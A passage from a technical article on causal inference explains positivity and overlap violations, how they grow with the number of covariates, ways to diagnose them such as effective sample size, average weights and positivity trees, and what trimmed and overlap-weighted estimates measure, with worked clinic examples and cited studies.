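| Study a narrower population | Works | Works |
| Study a different policy or effect | Works | Works |
| Report a range of possible values | Works | Works |

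More data is the natural remedy for a practical violation, but it can't always fix one. If age is recorded exactly, hardly any two patients share a value, and no finite sample will contain treated and untreated people at every age. Analysts then have to group similar ages or use a model. The same problem arises when there are many covariates.

Fitting a model can also obscure which kind of violation is present. For their sample, Zivich and colleagues suggest a logistic regression that assumes $V$ and $W$ do not interact in their effect on treatment. Fitted to the counts above, it estimates that people in the empty cell have about a 6% chance of going untreated. The estimate is the same whether the true chance is 1% or zero. A random forest, which is more flexible, gives similar probabilities if each of its final groups must contain at least ten people. With a minimum of five, it can estimate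 a chance of exactly zero, and the analyst then notices the problem because the weighted estimator divides by zero and fails.

Dropping the empty cell avoids relying on the model, but the estimate then covers only 231 of the 246 people. Among those 231, adjusting for $V$ and $W$ gives an effect of −14 percentage points on the probability of the outcome. The effect in the full sample could be anywhere from −16 to −10 points, depending on what would have happened to the other 15 people without treatment, before allowing for sampling error.

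Petersen, Porter and colleagues describe such responses as "trading off proximity to the initial target of inference for identifiability" in *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption* (2010; journal version 2012). They discuss four: restricting the sample, changing the intervention, adjusting for fewer covariates, and, when a curve summarizes effects across doses or types of patient, giving more weight to the parts of the curve that the data cover well.

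The thin clinic's average treatment effect is −1, but each of three changes to the analysis gives a positive number. Restricting the sample to group A gives +2. Changing the intervention to "treat only patients whose propensity is above 5%" leaves group B untreated and gives an effect of +1 across the whole population, compared with treating nobody. Leaving group out of the adjustment gives the plain comparison of about +1.77, which isn't a causal effect for the clinic's population.

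To make the choice less arbitrary, Porter recommends defining a family of estimands in advance, ordered by distance from the original. The analyst then estimates the bias for each by simulating data from a fitted model, and chooses the closest estimand whose estimated bias is below a preset limit.

Porter also observes that changing the estimand often loses little when the violation is structural. The effect of a drug among patients who can safely take it is more useful to doctors than an average that includes patients who can't. When the violation is due to chance, the original question usually still matters, so changing the estimand gives the researcher a better estimate of a less interesting quantity.

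## Why do more covariates make overlap harder?

Adjusting for more covariates usually makes exchangeability more plausible, because the covariates are more likely to include whatever influenced both treatment and outcome. But more covariates also make treatment easier to predict, and positivity fails wherever treatment becomes fully predictable.

An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. A clinic treats half of its patients and records $p$ yes-or-no test results for each. Each test is positive for 55% of treated patients and 45% of untreated patients, and the results are independent within each group. A positive result multiplies the odds of treatment by $0.55/0.45\approx1.22$, and a negative result divides them by the same number.

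| Number of tests | Highest propensity | Best possible accuracy in predicting treatment | Patients with a propensity between 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 55% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.88 | 62% | 100% |
| 100 | above 0.999 | 84% | 52% |
| 1,000 | above 0.999 | 99.9% | 0.2% |

Positivity holds in every row, since no propensity is exactly 0 or 1. Strict overlap with a margin of 0.1 fails from the 11th test onwards. The table describes the population, so a larger sample would not change it.

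### A limit that does not grow with the number of covariates

D'Amour and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Strict overlap limits the total difference between the covariates of treated and untreated people, and the limit does not depend on $p$. The argument has three steps, shown here for a margin of $\eta=0.1$ and two groups of equal size.

The first step turns propensities into a ratio of densities. Let $f_1$ and $f_0$ be the densities of the covariates among treated and untreated people, and let $L(x)=f_1(x)/f_0(x)$. By Bayes' theorem, with equal groups,

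$$\frac{e(x)}{1-e(x)}=L(x).$$

A propensity between 0.1 and 0.9 therefore means that $L(x)$ lies between 1/9 and 9. (With unequal groups, the ratio of the group sizes also enters the formula.)

The second step limits the variance of $L$. Among untreated people, $L$ averages 1 because $f_1$ is a density. A quantity with mean 1 that stays between $b_{\min}$ and $b_{\max}$ has variance at most $(1-b_{\min})(b_{\max}-1)$, which here is $\tfrac89\times 8\approx 7.11$.

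The third step applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For any function $g$ of the covariates with finite variance,

$$
\begin{aligned}
\big|E[g\mid D=1]-E[g\mid D=0]\big| &= \big|E\big[(g-E[g\mid D=0])(L-1)\,\big|\,D=0\big]\big|\\
&\le \sqrt{7.11}\;\mathrm{sd}(g\mid D=0).
\end{aligned}
$$

The two groups' averages of $g$ can thus differ by at most about 2.67 standard deviations. Now choose $g$ to be the weighted sum of covariates that points in the direction of the difference in means. If $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the vectors of covariate means in the two groups, the result is

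$$\lVert\mu_1-\mu_0\rVert\le 2.67\sqrt{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix among the untreated. For independent covariates with variance 1, $\lambda=1$. The squared mean differences then add up to at most 7.11, however many covariates there are, and the average difference satisfies

$$\frac1p\sum_{k=1}^p\big|\mu_1^{(k)}-\mu_0^{(k)}\big|\le\frac{2.67}{\sqrt p}.$$

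This is 0.27 standard deviations for 100 covariates and 0.027 for 10,000. The means of one covariate may still differ by as much as 2.67 standard deviations, but only if all the other covariates have equal means.

Strict overlap also limits how accurately covariates can predict treatment. The best guess about a person's treatment is correct with probability $e(x)$ or $1-e(x)$, whichever is larger, so no classifier can exceed 90% accuracy in the population. Strict overlap also limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much information the covariates carry about which group a person belongs to, to at most $0.8\ln 9\approx1.76$. With $p$ covariates, the average new information per covariate is therefore at most about $1.76/p$.

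Data can satisfy all these limits and still lack strict overlap. In the clinic example, a margin of 0.1 already fails at 11 tests, but the limit on information rules it out only above 87 tests, and the limit on means only above 176.

With normally distributed covariates, any difference in means between groups breaks strict overlap. If there is only one covariate and the difference is small, only the few people in the tails have extreme propensities, but with many covariates, most people can have them. If 100 independent covariates each differ by a tenth of a standard deviation, about 5% of people have propensities outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9. With 1,000 covariates, 82% of people are outside that range, and with 10,000, fewer than one person in a million is inside it.

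Strong correlation between covariates loosens the limit on the average difference in means. If every pair of covariates has a correlation of 0.5, $\lambda$ grows in proportion to $p$, and the limit stays near 1.9 instead of falling towards zero. Large differences are then compatible with strict overlap, though correlation doesn't guarantee strict overlap.

### Assuming that treatment depends on little

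One way out is to assume that treatment depends on only a few of the covariates. If the propensity is a function of ten covariates out of 1,000, strict overlap for those ten implies strict overlap for all of them. Another is to assume that a hidden variable $U$, such as a patient's general type, determines the chance of treatment, and that the recorded covariates say nothing more about treatment once $U$ is known. In that case

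$$e(X)=E[\,P(D=1\mid U)\mid X\,],$$

so the propensity given the covariates is an average of propensities given $U$ and cannot be more extreme than they are.

D'Amour and colleagues warn that such models also restrict what the confounders can be. If ten of the 1,000 covariates determine the propensity, adjusting for those ten must be enough for exchangeability. In the hidden-variable model, if $U$ also affects the outcome directly, adjusting for imperfect measurements of it generally leaves some confounding. Both models exclude a doctor who follows a fixed rule based on the whole record.

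### Keeping what predicts the outcome

Another approach is to replace the covariates with a summary. Using the propensity score doesn't improve overlap, even though it is a single number, because it keeps everything in the covariates that predicts treatment. The same is true of any balancing score, which is a summary from which one can compute the propensity score.

A prognostic score instead keeps what predicts the outcome. In *Deconfounding Scores*, D'Amour and Franks (2021) place both kinds of score in a wider class of summaries that improve overlap without biasing the estimate. In *Deconfounding Scores and Representation Learning for Causal Effect Estimation with Weak Overlap*, Clivio, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) develop the idea for the average effect on the treated. They measure poor overlap by $\mathcal O$, the average of $L^2$ among the untreated, which equals 1 when the two groups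 have the same covariate distribution. If the noise in untreated outcomes has constant variance, one term of the efficiency bound is proportional to $\mathcal O$.

For a summary $\phi(X)$, they prove that $\mathcal O(\phi(X))\le\mathcal O(X)$ and that the bias from adjusting only for the summary is at most

$$\sqrt{E\big[\operatorname{var}(m_0(X)\mid\phi(X))\,\big|\,D=0\big]}\;\times\;\sqrt{\mathcal O(X)-\mathcal O(\phi(X))},$$

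where $m_0(X)$ is the mean untreated outcome given the covariates. The second factor is the improvement in overlap. The first is zero if the summary keeps everything that predicts the untreated outcome, in which case the improvement costs nothing in bias. With 1,000 independent normal covariates that each differ by a tenth of a standard deviation, $\mathcal O=e^{10}\approx22{,}000$. If only 50 of them affect the untreated outcome, adjusting for those 50 is enough, and $\mathcal O$ falls to $e^{0.5}\approx1.65$.

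This supports the common advice to leave out instrumental variables, which predict treatment but have no other connection with the outcome. But analysts must learn which covariates matter from the same data. Clivio and colleagues simulated 500 people with 1,000 covariates, of which 20 mattered. With poor overlap and a strong relation between covariates and outcome, a weighting estimator that used all the covariates had a root mean squared error of 3.59. Using an estimated prognostic score instead reduced the error to 0.96 when the outcome model could pick out the relevant covariates, but raised it to 4.46 when the model could not. Using an estimated propensity score gave an error of 2.46 in both cases. Most of the error was bias, so the quality of the models mattered more than the gain in overlap.

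### Balancing the covariates directly

Analysts can also choose weights that make the groups' covariate averages match, without estimating the propensity. Stable balancing weights, for example, are the least variable non-negative weights that bring each group's averages within a chosen tolerance of the overall averages.

Matching averages is a weaker requirement than overlap. Suppose half of the treated patients are 40 years old, the other half are 80, and we want to estimate how patients aged 60 would do under treatment. Weighting the treated patients equally matches the average age exactly, even though none of them is 60. The weighted average of their outcomes is right if the outcome under treatment changes linearly with age. If 60-year-olds do unusually well or badly, the estimate is wrong, and we can't detect the error from these data.

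Bruns-Smith and Feller (2022), in *Outcome Assumptions and Duality Theory for Balancing Weights*, show that balancing weights in general replace the overlap assumption with an assumption about the outcome. If the outcome can depend on the covariates in any way, every set of weights other than the density ratio can have arbitrarily large bias. If the analyst restricts the possible outcome functions, the worst-case bias is finite even without overlap. Bruns-Smith and Feller propose the smallest worst-case bias that any weights can achieve as a better measure of the problem than whether overlap holds.

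In one of their examples, a covariate is uniformly distributed between 1 and 2 in the observed group and between 1.01 and 2.01 in the target group. Overlap fails, but if the mean outcome always lies between $-B$ and $B$, the smallest worst-case bias is only $0.02B$. In another example, the covariate is normally distributed with variance 1 in both groups, but the means are 100 and −100. Overlap holds, but the two groups' covariate values would be far apart in any real sample.

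For linear outcomes, balancing is a form of regression. *Augmented balancing weights as linear regression* (2023) proves that any linear balancing weights give the same estimate as fitting ordinary least squares and applying its coefficients to the reweighted covariate averages, so choosing weights instead of a regression doesn't avoid an outcome model.

Choi and Brookhart (2025), in *Modeling Versus Balancing Approaches to Addressing Instrumental Variables in Weighting*, compared balancing with two methods of selecting covariates. The outcome-adaptive lasso shrinks the propensity model's coefficients for covariates that have little association with the outcome. Stable confounder selection adds covariates in order of importance to find the point where the estimate stabilizes. Each simulated data set had two confounders, two covariates that predicted only the outcome and two instruments, and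 the rest were irrelevant. They combined each method with a doubly robust estimator.

The results below are for 500 patients, 40 covariates, strong instruments and a treatment effect of 1 for everyone. The benchmark uses only the confounders and outcome predictors, which an analyst usually could not identify.

| Method | Mean squared error, uncorrelated covariates | Mean squared error, correlation 0.5 | Coverage of 95% intervals, correlation 0.5 |
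|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 0.035 | 0.067 | 94% |
| All covariates | 0.096 | 0.342 | 96% |
| Outcome-adaptive lasso | 0.072 | 0.230 | 95% |
| Stable confounder selection | 0.064 | 0.113 | 83% |
| Stable balancing weights | 0.051 | 0.056 | 97% |

With correlated covariates, 36% of propensities fell outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9, compared with 16% when the covariates were uncorrelated. In the correlated case, balancing did better than the benchmark, which still used some very large weights. But the simulated outcomes were linear in the covariates, so matching covariate averages was enough to remove the confounding. The table therefore provides little evidence of how balancing would perform if the outcomes were nonlinear in the covariates.

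Choi and Brookhart also reanalysed data on 996 heart patients, 698 of whom received the drug abciximab. They expanded seven patient characteristics to 21 terms by adding squares and interactions, which made the limited overlap worse. Every method gave an estimated reduction in six-month mortality of 5.2 or 5.5 percentage points. The standard error was 1.7 points with balancing weights and 2.1 with ordinary propensity weights.

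Balancing becomes much harder when covariates outnumber observations. In *Risk-Calibrated Balancing for High-Dimensional Causal Extrapolation*, Yang, Lei and colleagues (2026) analysed gene-perturbation data with 48 control profiles and 500 covariates. Standard balancing weights concentrated on a few controls and barely reduced the imbalance in the population. Yang and colleagues instead add a regression correction and choose its strength by estimating the prediction error for the treated group. Where overlap was weak, for every weighting method they tried, this reduced the error in most comparisons. However, the error estimate relies on a model of how outcomes depend on the covariates.

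### Text and embeddings

Text can contain confounders that are missing from tabular data. In intensive care, nurses' notes may mention confusion, an uncertain diagnosis or the family's wishes, any of which could affect both treatment and survival. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (Zhang and Cai, 2025) gives this as a reason to adjust for clinical notes, but finds that irrelevant words push estimated propensities towards 0 and 1. In the paper's simulation, treatment depended on one hidden confounder with good overlap, and the analyst saw only many indirect measurements of it. As the number of measurements increased, more estimated propensities fell below 0.03 or above 0.97.

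If the measurements carry no information about treatment beyond the confounder, the hidden-variable argument above shows that the true propensities cannot be that extreme, so the fitted model is wrong. Zhang and Cai address this by selecting a small set of words and penalizing any remaining dependence between the errors of the treatment and outcome models. Such dependence is a sign that the selection has dropped a confounder, but its absence does not prove exchangeability.

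The problem is worse when the treatment is a feature of the text. In *The Confounder Trap*, Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026) consider the effect of positive wording in product reviews on sales. A review also reveals the type of product, which is a possible confounder, so analysts adjust for a numerical representation of the text. But a representation of the full review also encodes words such as "loved" and "hated", which define the treatment.

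Let $R$ be the lowest possible error rate for predicting treatment from the representation. Neubrander and colleagues show that the share of documents with a propensity between $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$ is at most $R/\alpha$, because even the best guess about such a document is wrong with probability at least $\alpha$. If $R$ is 1%, at most 10% of documents have propensities between 0.1 and 0.9. D'Amour and colleagues had derived the same inequality to show how much of a sample analysts would have to discard to keep only people with moderate propensities.

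In simulated documents, Neubrander and colleagues found that 99.98% of propensities based on representations of the full text were outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9. Deleting the words that define the treatment before computing the representations reduced this to 1.7%, and the bias of a weighting estimator fell from 0.090 to 0.009, for a true effect of 0.5. They also tried erasing all linear information about treatment from the representation. This left almost no extreme propensities, but the bias was 0.110, the same as without any adjustment, because confounders predict treatment by definition and the erasure had removed them too.

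Deleting words also loses their context, so Neubrander and colleagues trained a neural language model with the words replaced by blanks and added a penalty for extreme propensities. On Amazon reviews with simulated outcomes, 87% to 98% of propensities fell between 0.1 and 0.9, compared with 2% to 6% for an earlier method that used the full text. For a yes-or-no outcome with strong confounding, the bias was still 0.10, compared with 0.23 without adjustment.

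## How can thin or missing support be detected?

If engineers have stored the whole logging policy, they can look up which actions it never takes. Most analysts have only the actions that were taken and, at best, their probabilities, so they have to look for signs of poor support in the data, which many never do. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, a review of 79 studies, found that 54 did not mention positivity and only 20 reported a check for violations.

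### Comparing propensities

A common first check is to estimate every unit's propensity and draw one histogram for the treated and another for the untreated. The warning sign is a range of propensities where one group has many units and the other has few or none. In the thin clinic, 66% of untreated patients have a propensity of 0.02, compared with 4% of treated patients. In the empty clinic, two-thirds of untreated patients have a propensity of 0, compared with none of the treated patients.

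The overlap coefficient is the area the two histograms share, which runs from 0 for separate distributions to 1 for identical ones. Aurensanz-Crespo, Rodríguez-Leal and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a practical handbook for choosing among causal inference methods*, simulated four common estimation methods and found that almost all performed poorly when this overlap was low. But the coefficient measures how similar the groups are, and missing support may hardly change it. It is 0.38 in the thin clinic and 0.33 in the empty one.

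Propensities also don't show which characteristics cause the problem. A propensity of 0.02 could belong to an old patient with mild disease or a young one with an allergy. Chatton and colleagues point out that extreme propensities identify individuals but not the subgroups they belong to, and that the values can change substantially with the model used to estimate them.

### Large weights and effective sample size

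The largest weights show how much an estimate depends on a few people. *Teaching hospitals and their influence on survival after valve replacement procedures* (Maldonado-Cañón, Buitrago and colleagues, 2023) studied 3,517 Colombian patients, 1,051 of whom had their operation in a teaching hospital. The propensity model had a c statistic of 0.91, which is a sign of poor overlap because it means that a random teaching-hospital patient had a higher propensity than a random patient from another hospital 91% of the time.

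Three-quarters of the weights were at most 1.64, but the largest was 504.91, which implies a propensity of about 0.2% for the kind of hospital that patient went to. The weights in each group should add up to roughly the size of the whole sample, so this one patient would account for about a seventh of their group's total.

Geography explains much of this. Three outlying regions supplied 44% of the patients in other hospitals but only 3% (36 people) of those in teaching hospitals. Some insurers also had agreements with particular teaching hospitals. Region alone would give each of those 36 people a weight of about 31 (1,113/36), so the weight of 505 must come from a combination of characteristics or an error in the model. Maldonado-Cañón and colleagues concluded that positivity failed. They kept only patients with propensities between 0.1 and 0.9, which reduced the largest weight to 9.95.

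The largest weight says nothing about the rest. The effective sample size uses all of them:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

It comes from the variance of a weighted average. If the outcomes are independent with the same variance $\sigma^2$, and the weights are fixed, then

$$\operatorname{var}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_iY_i}{\sum_i w_i}\right)=\sigma^2\,\frac{\sum_i w_i^2}{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n_{\text{eff}}}.$$

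An ordinary average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ outcomes would have the same variance.

Take 1,000 records, of which 990 have a weight of 1 and 10 have a weight of 100. The weights add up to 1,990 and their squares to 100,990, so

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1{,}990^2}{100{,}990}\approx 39.$$

The ten heavy records carry just over half of the total weight. The standard error is about five times what 1,000 equally weighted records would give.

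Analysts with several sets of weights can compute the effective sample size for each. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) does this for weights that adjust for the initial choice of treatment and weights that adjust for artificial censoring, where the analyst discards a person's later records. Both reduced the effective sample size, which after five years was about 25% to 35% of the original number of people, even in a cohort selected for better overlap.

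### When perfect weights hide missing actions

Effective sample size can rise when support disappears, because only actions that someone took have weights. In the thin clinic with 10,000 patients, the weights of 2 in group A and 50 in group B give an effective sample size of 385. If the clinic stops treating group B, the weights of 50 disappear and the effective sample size rises to 2,500, the number of treated patients in group A, even though the data no longer include any treated patients from group B. Porter likewise describes how the variance of an estimate can fall while its bias rises quickly as the number of treated people in a subgroup falls from a few to none.

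The weights in a log can look perfect even when support is missing. Suppose the logging policy chooses uniformly at random among 5 of 10 actions, and the target policy chooses uniformly at random among all 10. Every logged action then has weight $0.1/0.2=0.5$. Because the weights are equal, the effective sample size equals the number of records, but the log contains no data on the five actions that make up half of the target policy's choices.

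*Positivity Sized-Up Effectively* (Hofstede, 2026) criticizes the usual effective sample size formula for assuming that outcomes vary equally in the observed data and in the population the analyst wants to imitate. The thesis proposes a "targeted" version, which compares the variance of the weighted estimate with that of a simple estimate from a randomized experiment of the same size. This version can also fail to detect missing overlap. Hofstede simulated 500 people and moved the treated and untreated groups' covariates increasingly far apart. For the ordinary weighted estimator, the targeted effective sample size fell at first but then rose, reaching 100% of the sample once the groups were completely separate. At that point, each person's probability of receiving the action they received was 1, so every weight was 1.

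The average weight does respond to missing actions. Theorem 2 of Sachdeva and colleagues states that its expected value and the support divergence, the average probability that the target policy places on unsupported actions, add up to 1:

$$E\Big[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}\Big]+\mathcal D(\pi\mid\pi_0)=1.$$

The expected average weight is the probability that the target policy places on supported actions, which follows from the earlier proof for IPS with every reward set to 1. One minus the average weight therefore estimates the support divergence. In the log with 5 of 10 actions, it gives $1-0.5=0.5$, the correct value. For "treat everybody" in the empty clinic, it also gives about 0.5. The calculation needs only the logged propensities, not the logging policy's probabilities for all the other actions. Averaging within subgroups can also locate the gap,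 since the average is about 1 in group A and 0 in group B.

Sachdeva and colleagues checked the theorem with logging policies that left out different shares of the actions. The average weight plus the true divergence approached 1 as the logs grew. They also give an error bound. If every supported action has a logging probability of at least $p_{\min}$, the average weight is within $\epsilon$ of its expected value with probability at least

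$$1-2\exp(-2n\epsilon^2p_{\min}^2).$$

For $\epsilon=0.05$ and 95% confidence, this takes about 74,000 records if $p_{\min}=0.1$ and 7.4 million if $p_{\min}=0.01$. The bound covers the worst case, and many logs need far fewer. In the thin clinic, the average weight has a standard error of 0.05 with 10,000 patients.

With 100 patients, that standard error is 0.5, so the average weight can no longer reliably distinguish the two clinics. A sample this small often contains no treated patient from group B, and the average is then about 0.5 even though treatment was possible for everyone. Missing support can only lower the expected average, so an average well above 1 must be due to chance or incorrect propensities.

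Analysts often discard this signal without noticing. A self-normalized estimator divides the weighted sum of rewards by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$:

$$\hat V_{\text{SN}}(\pi)=\frac{\sum_i w_ir_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Normalizing the weights usually makes the estimate more stable, but it also rescales them to average 1. In the log with 5 of 10 actions, each weight of 0.5 becomes 1, and the estimate is the mean reward of the five supported actions, regardless of what the other five would have earned. The effective sample size can't be used to detect the rescaling, because it stays the same when every weight is multiplied by the same number. Recording the average weight before normalizing solves this problem.

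In observational studies, analysts often use stabilized weights, whose numerator is the overall share of people who received the action rather than 1. Hofstede reports that the most common test aimed specifically at positivity is to check whether the mean of these weights is close to 1. Averaging over treated and untreated patients together can make a violation harder to detect. In the empty clinic, this mean is 0.875 even though half of the patients have no chance of treatment.

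### When the propensity model is wrong

All of these checks can mislead if the estimated propensities are wrong. Suppose an analyst studying the empty clinic omits group from the propensity model. The model then gives every patient a propensity of 0.25, the share of all patients who were treated. The table shows the results for 10,000 patients when the target policy is "treat everybody".

| | Thin clinic | Empty clinic | Empty clinic, group left out |
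|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest propensity of treatment | 0.02 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Overlap coefficient | 0.38 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Largest weight | 50 | 2 | 4 |
| Effective sample size | 385 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Average weight | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| IPS estimate of $E[Y(1)]$ | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| True $E[Y(1)]$ | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The last column has the best diagnostics and the worst estimate. Less obvious mistakes can have the same effect. In another of Hofstede's simulations, the true propensities depended on squares and interactions of the covariates, but the analyst fitted a logistic regression that omitted those terms. The targeted effective sample size barely changed as this error grew.

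A propensity model can also make violations appear where none exist. A decision tree that keeps splitting until each final group contains one person will assign everyone a propensity of 0 or 1, even in a randomized trial. Aurensanz-Crespo and colleagues list a misspecified propensity model among the common causes of apparent near-violations. Comparing several models helps, as does checking whether about 5% of people with an estimated propensity of, say, 5% received the treatment. The second check can't detect an omitted covariate, however. In the last column of the table, for example, exactly 25% of the patients with an estimated propensity of 25% received treatment.

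### Simulating the bias

Weights and propensities don't show how far off the final estimate might be. Wang, Petersen and colleagues, in *Diagnosing Bias in the Inverse Probability of Treatment Weighted Estimator*, proposed estimating this bias by simulation and applied the method to two studies of HIV treatment. The method is a parametric bootstrap, meaning that it draws new data sets from a fitted model. Porter describes the steps:

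1. Fit a model for the propensities and another for the outcomes.
2. Treat both models as the truth. The effect in this artificial population is known, because it is the effect that the outcome model predicts.
3. Simulate many data sets of the original size. Draw the covariates from the sample, then draw treatments and outcomes from the models.
4. Apply the estimator to each data set, refitting its models every time. The average estimate minus the known effect is the estimated bias.

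Porter suggests treating the result as a warning sign if the estimated bias is at least as large as the standard error, or if subtracting that bias would change the study's conclusion. The bias estimate is optimistic by design because it excludes most of the bias from choosing the wrong models.

In one of Porter's simulations, 1,000 people had propensities between 0.001 and 1, and the true effect was 1. A weighting estimator had a bias of 0.54. With correct models, the bootstrap estimated the bias at 0.42 on average, and the estimate was larger than the standard error in all ten samples that Porter checked. When the propensity model omitted an important covariate, the estimator's total bias, which now included confounding, rose to 1.55, but the bootstrap estimate fell to 0.13 because the artificial data came from a model with less extreme propensities.

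The bootstrap did less well in a simulation with 200 people and a covariate that had a correlation of 0.95 with treatment. It estimated the weighting estimator's bias at 0.08, even with correct models, when the actual bias was 0.23. Automatic variable selection worsened the underestimate by dropping that covariate from the outcome model, since treatment already contained nearly the same information. To correct this, Porter forced the estimated propensity into the outcome model, which raised the estimated bias from 0.07 to 0.14.

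When support is missing altogether, the bootstrap estimate of bias depends on what the outcome model assumes where there are no data. Suppose the model for the empty clinic gives treatment the same effect in both groups. It then predicts +2 for treated patients in group B, so the artificial population has a mean of 2 under treatment. The self-normalized estimate is also 2, so the bootstrap estimate of its bias is zero, although the real error is +3. Ordinary IPS gives 1, so the bootstrap estimate of its bias is −1, although the real bias is +2. Subtracting the estimated bias would move the IPS estimate from 1 to 2, further from the true value of −1. Porter warns against using the method to correct estimates.

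### Finding the affected subgroup

Decision trees can describe the people who lack support. A tree splits the sample with a series of questions, such as "Is the patient over 75?", and gives the share treated in each subgroup. Karavani, Bak and Shimoni (2019), in *A discriminative approach for finding and characterizing positivity violations using decision trees*, choose the splits so that, as far as possible, everyone in a subgroup received the same treatment. *Hierarchical Bias-Driven Stratification for Interpretable Causal Effect Estimation* (2024) instead chooses splits that make treated and untreated people within a subgroup more alike, and does not estimate effects in subgroups that violate positivity.

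PoRT (Positivity Regression Trees) builds many small trees instead of a single large one. As Chatton and colleagues explain, it starts with one tree for each covariate and looks for subgroups that meet a minimum size and have a probability of the action below a threshold. The analyst sets both values. PoRT sets aside any covariate that already produced such a subgroup, then builds trees for pairs of the remaining covariates, and so on up to a chosen number of covariates per tree. One proposed probability threshold is $5/(\sqrt n\,\ln n)$, where $n$ is the sample size.

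Chatton and colleagues applied PoRT to 6,224 university students, 1,175 of whom had experienced violence in childhood. With a threshold of 0.7% and a minimum subgroup size of 1% of the sample, the algorithm found no subgroup in which childhood violence was too rare to study. They then asked how childhood violence would affect dating violence if everybody were highly religious. Answering this also requires highly religious students in every subgroup, both with and without childhood violence. The algorithm flagged 13 subgroups among students who had experienced violence and one among those who had not. One of these subgroups consisted of 57 students whose parents' education fell within particular below-average ranges, and about 2% of them were highly religious.

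Someone who knows the subject can use the subgroup's description to judge why support is thin or missing. Chatton and colleagues considered a structural violation unlikely in this subgroup, since people can be religious whatever their parents' education.

The algorithm examined many subgroups, so some flags will be due to chance. The smallest flagged subgroup had 12 students, none of them highly religious. If the true share of highly religious students were 10%, this would happen 28% of the time. The algorithm can also miss violations that involve more covariates than the chosen limit, or subgroups just above the threshold. Continuous doses have separate measures, such as the non-overlap ratio.

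## What do trimmed, reweighted and clipped estimates measure?

Analysts who find very large weights usually try to get rid of them. Some drop patients with extreme propensities, as in the Colombian study of valve replacements. Others keep everyone but switch to a formula that gives less extreme weights, or cap the weights at some maximum. Dropping patients and switching formulas both change the population whose average effect the study estimates, but capping generally gives a result that isn't the average effect in any population.

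### Choosing whom to average over

Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2016), in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, put most of these methods into one formula. Let $h(x)\ge 0$ be how much a unit with covariates $x$ counts. The estimand is then

$$\tau_h=\frac{E[h(X)\,\tau(X)]}{E[h(X)]},$$

where $\tau(X)$ is the average effect among units with covariates $X$. To estimate it, the analyst gives treated units the weight $h(x)/e(x)$ and untreated units the weight $h(x)/(1-e(x))$, and compares the two weighted averages. Treated units with covariates $x$ occur in proportion to $e(x)$, so the weight cancels the propensity and leaves $h(x)$. The same happens among the untreated. Both groups then represent the same population, in which each kind of unit counts $h(x)$ times its original share.

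The table applies five choices of $h$ to the thin clinic. The standard errors are for 10,000 patients whose outcomes have variance 1 around their group's mean. They leave out the uncertainty about which patients enter the sample, so the first one is slightly below the 0.060 given earlier.

| Method | $h(x)$ | Group B's share of the population measured | Average effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
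| Ordinary inverse weighting | $1$ | 50% | −1 | 0.052 |
| Trimming at 0.1 | 1 if $0.1<e(x)<0.9$, otherwise 0 | 0% | +2 | 0.028 |
| Overlap weights | $e(x)(1-e(x))$ | 7% | +1.56 | 0.027 |
| Effect on the treated | $e(x)$ | 4% | +1.77 | 0.027 |
| Effect on the untreated | $1-e(x)$ | 66% | −1.97 | 0.068 |

All five effects are correct for their own populations. The average effect is negative whenever group B makes up more than one-third of the population. If treatment had the same effect on everyone, all five would be equal, and an analyst could choose the most precise method.

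### Trimming

Dropping patients can make an estimate more precise even though it leaves less data. *Moving the Goalposts* (Crump, Hotz and colleagues, 2006) shows this for a population with two groups. In the clinic, the estimated effect has a standard error of 0.028 in group A and 0.101 in group B, where treatment is rare. The average of the two effects has a standard error of 0.052, so dropping group B nearly halves the standard error.

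If groups A and B are the same size and their estimates have variances $V_A$ and $V_B$, the average of the two estimates has variance $\tfrac14(V_A+V_B)$. Dropping B lowers the variance when $V_A$ is smaller than this, which means $V_B>3V_A$. If half of group A receives treatment and outcomes are equally variable everywhere, this happens when group B's propensity is below about 9%.

Crump and colleagues extend the argument to any set of covariates. If the outcome variance is constant, the effect can be estimated most precisely in the subpopulation with propensities between some $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. The best $\alpha$ depends on the distribution of propensities, but 0.1 is often a good approximation. The rule does not use the outcomes, so an analyst who follows it cannot choose the cutoff to get a preferred result.

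The rule can remove most of a sample. In a well-known data set on job training, it kept 312 of 2,675 people. It would also discard nearly every patient in the earlier example with 1,000 test results.

Estimates can also depend heavily on the cutoff. Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky compared medical spending by white and Hispanic Americans after adjusting for 31 characteristics. The comparison was descriptive, with ethnicity in place of treatment, but the weighting works the same way. The estimated difference was \$699 with everybody included, \$611 after discarding people with propensities below 0.01 or above 0.99, \$1,326 with cutoffs of 0.05 and 0.95, and \$1,171 with cutoffs of 0.1 and 0.9. Each cutoff defines a different population, and sampling error adds to the differences.

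Stürmer and colleagues proposed another form of trimming in 2010. As Li, Schuemie and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Real-world performance of large-scale propensity score adjustment strategies*, the analyst first removes patients with propensities in ranges where only one treatment group is present. The analyst then removes a set fraction of the patients whose treatment was most at odds with their propensity, namely treated patients with the lowest propensities and untreated patients with the highest.

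This second step can leave treated and untreated groups that no longer represent the same population. If it removed 10% of each treatment group in the thin clinic, the 260 treated patients dropped would include all 100 from group B, but the 4,900 untreated patients in group B would stay. The treated average would then describe only group A, while the untreated average would describe both groups. Trimming at fixed cutoffs avoids this because it removes everyone whose propensity falls outside the cutoffs, treated or not.

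### Why overlap weights minimize variance

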